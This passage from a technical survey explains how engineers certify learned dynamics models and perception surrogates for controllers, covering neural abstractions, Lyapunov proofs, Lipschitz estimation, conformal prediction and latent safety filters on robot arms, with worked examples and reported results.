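*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) proves the corresponding result for continuous time, where the bound on the gap grows like e^(Lt). The bound depends on L, the learned model's Lipschitz constant, which an engineer can calculate, and on the model's error at the states the plant actually visits. It is often far too pessimistic because L cannot be negative, so in continuous time the bound grows even when the controller pulls nearby states together. Verifiers usually get tighter results by adding the disturbance to the reachable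 set at every step.

### Certifying a network against known equations

If the engineer has equations for the plant, a solver can supply the error bound. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, start from equations of the form ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. They train a network N to imitate f on a stated region and then certify the imitation:

1. Train N on states sampled from the region.
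2. Choose a tolerance ε and have a solver search the whole region for a state where f(x) and N(x) differ by more than ε.
3. If the solver finds one, add it and some nearby states to the training data, and return to step 1.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, ε is a certified error bound.

The solver, dReal, can handle formulas that contain sines, exponentials and roots. Its search covers every state in the region, unlike a test on held-out data.

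Abate and colleagues then replace the equations with

ẋ = N(x) + d, where the size of d is at most ε

and call the result a *neural abstraction*. Every trajectory of the equations within the region is also a trajectory of the abstraction, because d can equal f(x) − N(x) at each moment. As in counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a safety proof therefore carries over to the original, here the equations, while a counterexample may be spurious.

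Because the networks consist of ReLU units, they are linear on each of many pieces of the region, and SpaceEx, a program for piecewise linear systems, can compute the reachable sets. Abate and colleagues compared the method with Flow*, an established program that computes reachable sets from the equations directly:

| Benchmark | State variables | Flow* | Neural abstraction, total | Time spent certifying ε |
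|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 1.3 s | 215 s | 194 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 62 s | 219 s | 177 s |
| Exponential | 2 | Failed after 1,034 s | 308 s | 278 s |
| Water tank | 1 | No result | 49 s | 0.001 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | No result | 19 s | 0.5 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | No result | 59 s | 15 s |

Flow* was much faster on the first two problems. It gave no result on the last three, whose equations contain roots such as √x. Flow* relies on slopes, but the slope of √x becomes infinite at zero, so these equations have no Lipschitz constant there. The solver compares the values of f and N, so infinite slopes do not prevent it from certifying a bound.

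All six proofs cover only 1 to 2 units of time. Tighter error bounds also make the abstraction more complicated. In a separate test on the steam governor, increasing the number of hidden units from 10 to 20 lowered the average bound from 0.27 to 0.18 but raised the average number of linear pieces from 27 to 236. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) explores this trade-off with simpler abstractions, which are constant on each piece, and with curved ones.

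### From the equations to the machine

A neural abstraction extends the proof from the network to the equations, but the physical system may not follow those equations. The water tank's equation is ẋ = 1.5 − √x, where x is the water level, 1.5 the inflow and √x the outflow. Abate and colleagues proved that a nearly empty tank stays below a level of 2 for 2 units of time. If debris blocks the outlet of a real tank, the level rises by 1.5 per unit of time and passes 2 after about 1.3 units.

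Their definition allows for this second gap. The equations may include a disturbance, and the solver then has to show that the network's error and this disturbance together stay within ε. In the scalar example, suppose the coefficient is 1.10 in the model, 1.12 in the engineer's equation and 1.14 in the machine. For |x| ≤ 1, each gap is at most 0.02, so the total is at most 0.04 and the proof succeeds. The solver can bound the gap between the model and the equation, but someone has to measure the machine to bound the gap between the equation and the machine.

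Newer methods certify larger networks much faster, but they certify the same kind of gap. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, divide the region into boxes and replace the equations in each box with a linear formula and a guaranteed limit on its error. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 0.2, for example, the line 0.2x − 0.01 is off by at most 0.01. Halving the box's width cuts that limit to a quarter. A network verifier then compares N with the linear formula, and the program splits any box where the result is inconclusive.

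For a water tank network with three layers of 64 units, this took 0.56 seconds, while dReal took 459 seconds. For a spacecraft with seven state variables, it took 95 seconds, and dReal reached its one-hour time limit without returning an answer.

Mathiesen and colleagues also found a network that was accurate on average but had larger errors in some places. It predicted 50 future states of a small nonlinear system with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, or a typical error of about 0.045. With the tolerance set at 0.1, the program certified 99.03 percent of the region and found 29 counterexamples in the rest. An engineer could still use the certified part as the model's domain of validity, but would have to prove that the loop never leaves it.

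In another experiment, the reference was a learned network. The group trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the chaotic Lorenz equations, then trained a smaller network, with 67,000 parameters, to imitate it. After 89 hours, the program had checked about 3.5 million boxes against a tolerance of 0.6. A certified tolerance would carry a safety proof from the small network to the large one. Extending the proof to the Lorenz equations would require a bound on the error between the large network and the equations, and extending it to a physical system would also require a bound on the error between the equations and that system.

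### Proving stability for an unknown plant

When the plant's equations are unknown, the error bound has to come from measurements. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this case. It trains a network f̂ to predict how fast the plant's state changes, and then trains a controller together with a *Lyapunov function*.

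A Lyapunov function V resembles the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory, so the state must approach the target. If the plant follows ẋ = f(x), V changes at the rate ∇V · f, where ∇V is the slope of V in each direction. The solver can only check the model's rate, ∇V · f̂. The two are related by

∇V · f = ∇V · f̂ + ∇V · (f − f̂) ≤ ∇V · f̂ + Mδ

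where M is an upper limit on the size of ∇V and δ is an error bound for the model. If the solver proves that V falls at a rate of at least γ in the model, then V also falls in the plant as long as Mδ is less than γ.

Suppose the model's closed loop is ẋ = −0.5x and V = x². Then ∇V = 2x, and V changes at the rate 2x × (−0.5x) = −x². For |x| ≤ 1, |∇V| is at most M = 2. If the model's error is at most δ = 0.06, it can add at most Mδ = 0.12 to that rate, so V still decreases whenever |x| is at least 0.35. The proof therefore shows that the plant comes within 0.35 of the target, but not that it gets any closer.

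No fixed γ can work all the way to the target, because V stops falling there. Zhou and colleagues cover the small region around the target by assuming that the engineer already knows a linear approximation of the plant there.

### Filling the gaps between samples

The argument needs a δ that holds at every state, but measurements exist only at the sampled ones. Suppose z is an unsampled point, s is the nearest sample, and the distance between them is at most r. Going from z to s and back gives

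|f(z) − f̂(z)| ≤ |f(z) − f(s)| + |f(s) − f̂(s)| + |f̂(s) − f̂(z)|

The middle term is the model's error at a sample, called the *residual*, which the engineer can measure. If L_f and L_f̂ are Lipschitz constants of the plant and the model, the other two terms are at most L_f × r and L_f̂ × r. This gives

δ = largest residual + (L_f + L_f̂) × r

If the largest residual is 0.01, the Lipschitz constants add up to 5, and r = 0.01, then δ = 0.01 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.06.

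Making r small takes many samples. Suppose each variable runs from −1 to 1, and distance means the largest difference in any one variable. To put every point within 0.01 of a sample, the engineer needs 100 values of each variable. At a thousand samples per second, two variables would take ten seconds to cover (10,000 samples) and six would take about 32 years (10¹² samples). If the model has to be accurate for any action, each action variable multiplies the number of samples by another 100.

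Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples for a system with just two state variables. For two controlled systems, they report these values:

| | Path-following robot | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the plant's Lipschitz constant | 45 | 33.2 |
| Network's Lipschitz constant | 108 | 633.8 |
| Largest distance to a sample, r | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Largest residual | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Resulting error bound δ | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
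| Limit M on the slope of V | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| Mδ | 0.099 | 0.0196 |
| Certified rate of decrease γ | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Both proofs succeed by a narrow margin and depend on very small values of r that are hard to accept. The robot has two state variables, which together stay within 0.8 of the target, and one action between −5 and 5. Putting every combination of state and action within 0.0001 of a sample would take at least 4.8 trillion samples. Even r = 0.001 would take billions, and δ would then be 0.16, so the proof would fail. However, Zhou and colleagues tested the finished Lyapunov functions on the true equations and found them valid, so the conclusions appear to be right even if the sampling argument doesn't fully support them.

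For the pendulum, 95 percent of the combined Lipschitz constant comes from the network, so a smoother network would need far fewer samples. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives a simple upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant. Each layer's weights can stretch an input by at most some factor, and the limit is the product of these factors. For three layers with factors of 2, 3 and 4, the limit is 24. This limit is easy to compute but often much too high, and Zhou and colleagues used a more precise method.

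Engineers who have the system's equations can avoid sampling. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and proved that nearby trajectories draw closer together while they remain in a certain region. Their program bounds the relevant slopes over the whole region and then checks 1,024 extreme cases, whereas a grid with 100 values per variable would have needed 10²⁰ samples. Training took less than ten minutes.

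### Where the plant's Lipschitz constant comes from

The formula for δ contains L_f, which describes the plant between the samples, where nobody has measured it. Suppose the samples are 0.02 apart and the model matches every one of them. The plant may still have a spike of height 0.5 between two neighbouring samples, with a slope of at least 50. A plant without the spike would have produced the same data. The steepest slope between any two samples gives a lower bound on L_f, but no finite set of samples can give an upper bound. The same problem arose in black box checking, where the tester had to assume an upper bound on the number of states.

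The missing limit can come from physics. Gravity contributes (g/ℓ) × sin θ to a pendulum's angular acceleration, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared, ℓ is the length and θ is the angle. The slope of this term is at most g/ℓ, so an engineer who knows only that the pendulum is at least half a metre long knows that the slope is at most 19.62. Hu and colleagues assume a known list of the functions that can appear in the plant's equation, which also rules out unexpected spikes.

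Zhou and colleagues' method treats the plant as unknown but assumes that L_f is known. For the path-following robot, they calculated this crucial number from the derivatives of the plant's true equations, which also generated their noise-free training data.

Another approach is to estimate the limit statistically. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) estimates a Lipschitz constant for the model's error, f − f̂, instead of adding the constants of f and f̂. The result can be much smaller. In the scalar example, the plant's slope is 1.2 and the model's is 1.1, so the sum is 2.3 but the slope of the error is 0.1. In one of the paper's illustrations, the error's Lipschitz constant is 0.192, the largest distance to a training point is 0.363 and the largest training error is 0.116, which gives a δ of 0.186.

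They estimate the constant with extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of rare floods from yearly maxima:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of points, calculate the slope of the error between the points in each pair, and record the steepest.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a distribution with a finite upper end to the recorded maxima.
4. Take the estimated upper end, add a margin for uncertainty in the fit, and use the result as the Lipschitz constant.

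The method requires independent samples and a plant that always responds the same way to the same state and action. The theory behind it is exact only as the number of pairs in each batch tends to infinity. Knuth and colleagues also test how well the distribution fits, but such a test can only reject a poor fit, not prove that a fit is good. If a steep patch fills one part in 100,000 of the region, 1,000 random samples will miss it 99 percent of the time, and the maxima will then look the same as if the patch did not exist.

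Within these limits, the bounds held up well in simulation. Knuth and colleagues built a planner that keeps a robot in the region where the bound applies, with δ as its safety margin:

| Simulated system | Error bound δ | Largest distance from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable example | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor with six state variables | 0.134 | 0.008 |
| Robot arm with seven joints, avoiding a table | 0.111 | 0.107 |

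In the two-variable example, a planner that used the learned model without the bound strayed from its plan by as much as 15.2. In an illustrated run, it sent the arm into the table. The group suspects that this planner was exploiting the model's errors outside the trusted region, much as the *Doom* controller had exploited errors in its imagined game.

The planner's guarantee covers every plan if its three estimated Lipschitz constants are all high enough. Each is high enough with a probability of 97.5 percent, so all three are with a probability of about 93 percent. This probability applies to the estimates and not to individual runs, so if one estimate is too low, the guarantee fails for every plan.

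Later work changes some of these assumptions but still needs assumptions of this kind. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) derives three of its four Lipschitz constants by analysis and estimates the fourth from data. With finite data, that estimate holds only with a stated level of confidence. *Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026) does not require independent samples, which is useful because successive measurements of a running machine depend on each other. However, learning theory of this kind usually bounds a model's average error, while the safety argument needs a bound on the largest error. *Certified Feedforward Tracking for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) uses held-out data to bound the error with a chosen probability, but its guarantee still requires a Lipschitz constant for the unknown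 plant, which is also estimated from data.

### Contacts and other jumps

Some plants have no useful Lipschitz constant. Suppose a robot's finger moves towards the top edge of a block. At one height it just passes over the block, but a thousandth of a millimetre lower it catches the edge and pushes the block 10 millimetres. The outcome changes 10,000 times as much as the starting height. If the two heights are ten times closer together, the ratio is 100,000. Real materials bend a little, so the true ratio may have a limit, but that limit is likely to be far too high to give a useful δ.

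More data cannot fix this, because the output of an ordinary ReLU network has no jumps. Just above and just below the critical height, the network's predictions are almost identical, while the block's true movements are 0 and 10 millimetres. The prediction must therefore be wrong by about half the jump, 5 millimetres, or more on at least one side. Further training can narrow the range of heights with errors this large, but cannot eliminate them. The same limit applies when the engineer has exact equations. Neural abstractions can handle √x because its value changes continuously even where its slope is infinite, but a jump of 10 millimetres would force ε to be at least 5 millimetres.

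An engineer can instead use separate models for contact and free motion, each with its own error bound, and have the verifier allow for both outcomes whenever the finger is close to the edge. The proof then succeeds only if both outcomes are safe.

As a safeguard, Knuth and colleagues' program stops without a result if the estimated Lipschitz constant of the error is 1 or more. The estimate would probably be that high if the samples included contacts, but if the samples missed them, the contacts would not trigger the safeguard.

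Shen and Chou planned through contact when their robot arm pushed a T-shaped block. To make the learned model easier to verify, they penalised large reachable sets during training. This favours models in which similar starting states lead to similar outcomes, which can be wrong near the edge of a block, where a small difference can decide whether the finger catches the block or misses it. They report only a slight loss of accuracy, but average accuracy is a weak test of the model in that narrow range of states.

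## When a network stands in for the camera

An error bound on the next state is enough only if the controller receives the state, and many controllers receive a camera image instead. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, engineers know the equations of motion well. The position changes with speed and heading, and the heading changes with the angle of the wheels. But the controller chooses the wheel angle from an image, and no equation turns the aircraft's position into pixels. The pixels also depend on the light, the weather and the marks on the tarmac.

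A verifier needs an exact description of every image the controller could receive in a given state. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of an engineer who wants to prove that a controller recognises every image of a car 5 metres ahead. Nobody can define that set of images mathematically, but the set that a particular network can draw has an exact definition. Researchers therefore train a network to draw images for each state and verify the controller on those. The network replaces only the camera, and the equations of motion stay the same.

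### An aircraft that steers by camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a controller for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. The state consists of p, the distance in metres from the centre line, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. A program shrinks the image from a camera on the wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A neural network estimates p and θ from these 128 numbers, and a formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

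φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft parallel to the runway and 4 metres to one side of the centreline gets a steering angle of about 3 degrees back towards the centre.

To replace the camera, the group trained a *generative adversarial network* on 10,000 simulator images. This method trains two networks against each other, one to generate images (the generator) and one to distinguish them from the originals (the discriminator). The generator's inputs were p, θ and two *latent variables*, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. These differences came mainly from the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines where the dashes of the centre line appear. The generator's design was difficult for verifiers to handle, so the group then trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it.

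Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs (p, θ and the latent variables) and one steering angle as output. The verification then went as follows:

1. Divide the states into 16,384 rectangular cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every permitted value of the latent variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a box that contains every possible next state, and list the cells that the box touches.
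4. Count a starting cell as safe if no chain of such moves leads off the runway.

The group proved that an aircraft starting on the runway, within 10 degrees of the right heading, reaches a narrow band around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The undecided states on the runway were near its edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn.

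ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, repeated the analysis with a modified method and measured the share of cells it could prove safe:

| Steering decisions per second | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in the original study) | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

Steering more often normally improves control, so the fall comes from the method, not the aircraft. The aircraft moves at most 2.5 centimetres sideways in a hundredth of a second, while a cell is about 17 centimetres wide. A few states near the cell's edge cross into the next cell, so the verifier counts that whole cell as reachable. At the next step it may have to add the cell beyond. The percentages also depend on estimated limits on the network's output, which verification tools could confirm or refute for only about a fifth of the cells.

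Cai and colleagues reduced this kind of error by analysing two steps at once and tracking how the steering depends on the state. The final region around the centre line shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 240. Both methods used the same generator, so the smaller region is a more precise result about the same set of images.

### How close the images have to be

The taxiing proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Extending it to the simulator requires every simulator image to be close enough to one of these that the controller responds in much the same way. To check how close the images were, Katz and colleagues took each training image and searched the latent variables for the closest image the generator could produce for the same state. They compared two generators this way. One left out large parts of the centre line's dashes and had clearly larger distances.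 They used the other for the proof.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later tested the chosen generator on held-out simulator images. Its root-mean-square error was 0.041 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a typical pixel was wrong by about 4 percent of the full range. Over 128 pixels, this gives a distance of 0.041 × √128, or about 0.46, roughly the same as changing one black pixel to mid-grey. The generator scored 0.849 on a measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1.

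These are good matches, but a small distance between images does not guarantee a small difference in steering. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of image disturbances that made a taxiing controller leave the runway. Their own proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it does not cover an image at a distance of 0.46 from the nearest generated one. To include such images, the verifier would have to allow every pixel to vary a little, which the group left for later work. The training images also came from 200 metres of one simulated runway, so a real camera or another runway would need a separate comparison.

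The limits on the latent variables also affect what the proof covers. The group trained the generator with values between −1 and 1, but early verification results showed that it often produced flawed images near the ends of this range. They cut the range to ±0.8, which keeps 64 percent of the combinations of values. This hardly changed the distances to the training images, so it was a reasonable choice. But the latent variables have no physical units, and nobody can say which lighting or runway positions ±0.8 includes.

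Akinwande and colleagues gave their latent variables physical meanings, so that a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions such as lighting. They tested this on a simulated car that must brake for an obstacle. Cai and colleagues had earlier used a greyscale generator for this task and left 38.7 percent of 10,000 starting cells undecided. With the same generator and a better verifier, Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 that contained a failure. But that generator scored only 0.449 for structural similarity, so the complete result applies to a poor imitation of the camera. For the colour version of the task, their own generator scored 0.823, and they had settled over 80 percent of the cells. They state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

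### Drawing one image for each state

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, removed the latent variables, so their generator produces exactly one image for each physical state. They trained it to match the pixels of the original images, with extra weight on dark pixels, which usually show the moving object. They also penalised differences between the controller's actions on the generated and original images.

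A small example shows why this tightens the reachable set. Let x be an aircraft's distance from the centre line, and suppose the controller corrects half the distance it estimates from the image. If the estimate is wrong by e, the loop is

x⁺ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

Suppose e can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5 as the latent variables vary. Starting from |x| ≤ 1, the limit on |x| falls to 0.75, then 0.625, and approaches 0.5. If instead the generator draws one image per state and the estimate from that image is exact, e is always zero, and the limit falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and approaches zero.

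The smaller set is right only if the state determines the image. If e can stay at −0.5, the aircraft can remain 0.5 from the centre line indefinitely, and the proof with e = 0 would miss this. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by using simple simulated tasks in which the image depends only on the state. But on the taxiing aircraft's runway, the dashes appear in different places for the same p and θ, and a deterministic generator would have to leave out that variation.

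In a later revision of the paper, the group compared its deterministic generator with one that had latent variables, using the same verifier and starting sets. The reachable sets over a whole run were between 2 and 637 times smaller with the deterministic generator.

The revision also improves how the verifier divides up starting states that it can't settle. One task is balancing a pole on a cart, with four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Halving the range of every variable turns one box of states into 16, and left 21.88 percent of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds. Always splitting the variable with the widest range left 17.94 percent undecided. The new rule chooses which variable to split by how much it makes the controller's actions diverge, and left 8.18 percent undecided. It often split the cart's speed, which the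 specification hardly depends on but which changes the images that follow. All three results used the deterministic generator, so the improvement is due to the splitting rule and not to removing the latent variables.

These results concern the *surrogate loop*, which consists of the known equations, the controller and the images drawn by the network. The revision states this explicitly and leaves any transfer to the original loop, in which the simulator draws the images, for future work. The December 2025 version did include a claim about the original loop, which the group obtained by conformal prediction and which holds with a chosen probability.

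### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns errors measured in past runs into a bound for a new run. Suppose an engineer makes nine runs with the original camera and records the largest error in each run's position estimates. Sorted by size, the errors in metres are:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.25

The engineer is about to make a tenth run. If it is the same kind of run as the others, its error is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. There is therefore an 80 percent chance that it ranks among the eight smallest, and in that case it is at most 0.10, the eighth value in the list. So 0.10 is a bound with 80 percent probability. In general, for n past runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where

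k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 90 percent, k is 9 and the bound is 0.25. For 95 percent, k would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no finite bound. A finite bound at 95 percent requires at least 19 runs.

The method works for any model and any distribution of errors, but an inaccurate model gets a large bound. It assumes that the past runs, called *calibration runs*, and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments within one run usually aren't, because a camera that is wrong now will probably be wrong a tenth of a second later. The engineer therefore records one number for each whole run.

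The probability is over the random choice of both the calibration runs and the new run. For a given set of calibration runs, the true chance of staying within the bound may be higher or lower than the target. It typically varies by about 12 percentage points with nine runs and a target of 80 percent, and by about half a point with 1,500 runs and a target of 95 percent.

The probability is an average over all starting states, so it may not hold for a particular one. Suppose an aircraft faces the low sun in 5 percent of runs, and the error exceeds the bound in all of those runs and no others. The bound then holds with 95 percent probability overall, but it fails every time the aircraft taxis into the sun.

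### Joining a statistical bound to a proof

In the small example, a verifier can prove that if |e| ≤ 0.10 throughout a run starting from |x| ≤ 1, then |x| ≤ 0.16 after four steps. Conformal prediction gives the bound on |e| a probability of at least 80 percent, so the conclusion also has a probability of at least 80 percent. The proof adds no uncertainty, but it can't raise this guarantee above the one for the bound on |e|.

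The December version of the deterministic-generator paper applied conformal prediction to the gap between two runs from the same start, one with the simulator's images and one with the drawn images. The group recorded the largest gap during each pair of runs, found a 95 percent bound, and enlarged the final reachable set by that amount. They then counted how many of the cells that succeeded in test runs they could still prove successful:

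| Task | 95% bound on the gap | Proved for the surrogate loop | Proved after adding the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Swinging a pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

Only the last column supports a claim about the original loop. The drop is so large for the pole because the specification allows the pole to lean by at most 12 degrees. A gap of 0.093 radians is 5.3 degrees, so the verifier has to prove that the pole in the surrogate loop stays within 6.7 degrees. With latent variables, the bound on the gap was 1.472 radians, or 84 degrees, so no proof would be possible for this task.

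In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treated the camera and the network that reads its images as a single sensor, without using a generator. This sensor reports the true position plus an error, and they put a conformal bound on the error. A single bound for all states would have to be large enough for the positions where the error is largest, so they divided the positions into regions and gave each its own bound.

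Their test was a version of the hill-climbing task in which a network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The calculation has four steps:

1. Use 500 runs to choose the boundaries of the regions.
2. In another 1,500 runs, record the largest error in each region during each run.
3. Compute a conformal bound for each region, dividing the permitted 5 percent failure probability among them. With seven regions, each can have about 0.7 percent. The chance that any of the bounds fails is at most the sum, 5 percent.
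4. Compute the reachable set, allowing any error up to the bound for the region the car is in.

Using separate runs in step 1 keeps the choice of boundaries from making the calibration errors look too small.

| | Seven regions | Best earlier method, with bounds that vary over time |
|---|---|---|
| Total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Test runs with all errors within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
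| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |

The reachable sets were about 21 percent smaller but took five times as much computation. With only two regions, they were much larger than the earlier method's. Both coverage figures are consistent with the 95 percent target, given the number of runs.

The method needs 1,500 runs of the original loop, but the reachable set also covers sequences of errors that occurred in none of them, as long as each error is within its bound. An engineer can use the same bounds to check a new specification without making new runs. Counting failures in the 1,500 runs could, however, support a stronger claim about the failure rate than "at least 95 percent of runs are safe". If all of those runs had ended safely, the count would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.2 percent of such runs fail.

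### When new runs stop resembling the old ones

In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, the network that estimates position was trained on images without blur, but the calibration and test runs contained the same blur. They describe the blurred images as a realistic change of conditions, but the conformal bounds already accounted for the blur because it was present during calibration. The experiment shows that conformal prediction can cope with an inaccurate network, but not that its bounds remain valid when conditions change after calibration.

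A change in weather can make runs exceed the bound more often. Suppose an engineer calibrates a camera in clear weather, where 5 percent of runs exceed the bound, but 60 percent would exceed it in fog. If one run in five is now foggy, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60, or 16 percent. More calibration runs in clear weather would not reveal the increase. Adding foggy runs would help, but only if fog is about as common in calibration as in use, or if the engineer computes a separate bound for fog.

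Changing the controller can break the assumption even when the weather stays the same. A controller that keeps an aircraft within 2 metres of the centre line produces calibration images from that strip only. If a new version swings out to 8 metres, the camera will record views missing from the calibration runs, and the errors there may be much larger. Geng and colleagues therefore require calibration runs made with the controller they are verifying, so an adjusted controller needs new calibration runs as well as new test runs.

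A bound that fails in 5 percent of randomly chosen runs can fail in every run if an adversary can bring about the conditions that cause those failures, by painting marks on the runway or altering the camera's signal. Withstanding such an attack requires a deterministic error bound that covers every image the attacker could produce. That set is as hard to define as the set of images that show a car 5 metres ahead.

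## Robot arms guarded by a learned world model

For the taxiing aircraft, a network replaced the camera but the equations of motion stayed. A robot arm pulling a block out of a wooden tower has no equations simple enough to use, because friction and contact decide whether the tower falls. A network then has to replace both the camera and the physics. Roboticists guard such arms with *latent safety filters*, programs that check each proposed action in a learned world model and override it if the model predicts trouble. A filter of this kind has five learned parts:

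- An encoder compresses the latest camera images into a *code*, or latent state, z. In one arm experiment the code has 1,536 numbers.
- A dynamics model predicts the next code from the current code and an action.
- A failure classifier gives each code a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the code shows a failure such as a fallen tower. It learns from recorded images with failure labels.
- A value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.
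- A fallback policy chooses the action with the best predicted value.

The value function should satisfy the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z⁺) }

Here z⁺ is the code that the dynamics model predicts after action a. The value of a state is the lower of its own margin and the best value that any action can lead to. Suppose a leaning tower has a margin of 0.4, but every action leads to a value of −1. The tower is still standing, but its value is −1 because the robot can no longer save it. If an upright tower has a margin of 0.8 and the two possible actions lead to values of −1 and 0.6, its value is 0.6. The filter would block the first action and allow the second.

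Reinforcement learning adjusts V until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. In practice the program uses a slightly altered equation that makes learning more stable:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z⁺) }, with γ just below 1

All of this happens in runs that the dynamics model generates, and no new camera images arrive to correct them.

None of these parts is a proof. The learned V satisfies the equation only approximately, and nobody checks it over every code, so a positive value does not establish safety even inside the model. By contrast, Dutta and colleagues' theorem proved what their two networks would do. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) fairly describes such filters as "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees".

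### A car that jumped out of an obstacle

An error in the dynamics model can reach the filter, as an experiment with a simulated car shows. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on pictures of a car that had to avoid two regions. One of the regions was never entered in the training data. When they asked the model to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car entered it and then jumped to a safe position outside. A value function trained on such predictions learns that entering the region is harmless.

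The remedy was to treat the model's ignorance as a kind of failure. The group trained an *ensemble*, five or ten extra networks that each predict the next code. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ where data are missing. The filter measures their disagreement u as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

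where H measures how spread out a prediction is. Suppose every network gives a block an even chance of slipping left or right. The average is then no more spread out than each prediction, so u is zero, and the networks agree that the outcome is random. If half the networks are sure of left and half are sure of right, u is large.

The filter replaces the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε, so the value function learns to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar territory as well as actions that lead to known failures. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on held-out runs. That limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but it gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch.

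In a version of the car task with few records near the obstacle, the plain filter rated 30 percent of unsafe states as safe, while the new filter rated 5 percent as safe. From 181 difficult starting states, the new filter's fallback policy kept the car safe 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the plain filter's. The advantage disappeared when the training data included 500 or more random drives, which gave the plain filter enough examples of failure.

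The group also tested a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran it from 1,000 random starting positions:

| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter with ensemble | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The ensemble halved the failures, but the filter took control much more often. With a different control program, trained by imitation, the plain filter raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 percent. The ensemble filter cut it to 15 percent and left 28 percent of runs unfinished. A filter that relies on a wrong model can therefore cause more failures than no filter, since it may replace a harmless action with a harmful one.

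Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They took 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed and replayed the same actions with each filter switched on. The tower fell in 41 replays (82 percent) with the plain filter and in 4 (8 percent) with the ensemble filter. This is strong evidence that the ensemble helped, because the count comes from real towers and not from the model. But all 50 original runs were failures, so the replays do not measure how often the filter would interrupt good play. The blocks also started in the same arrangement as in training.

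If the networks disagree even about the fallback action, Seo and colleagues recommend that the robot stop and wait for a person. In their trials, the arm kept moving when they changed the colour of the target block but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### Networks that agree on a wrong prediction

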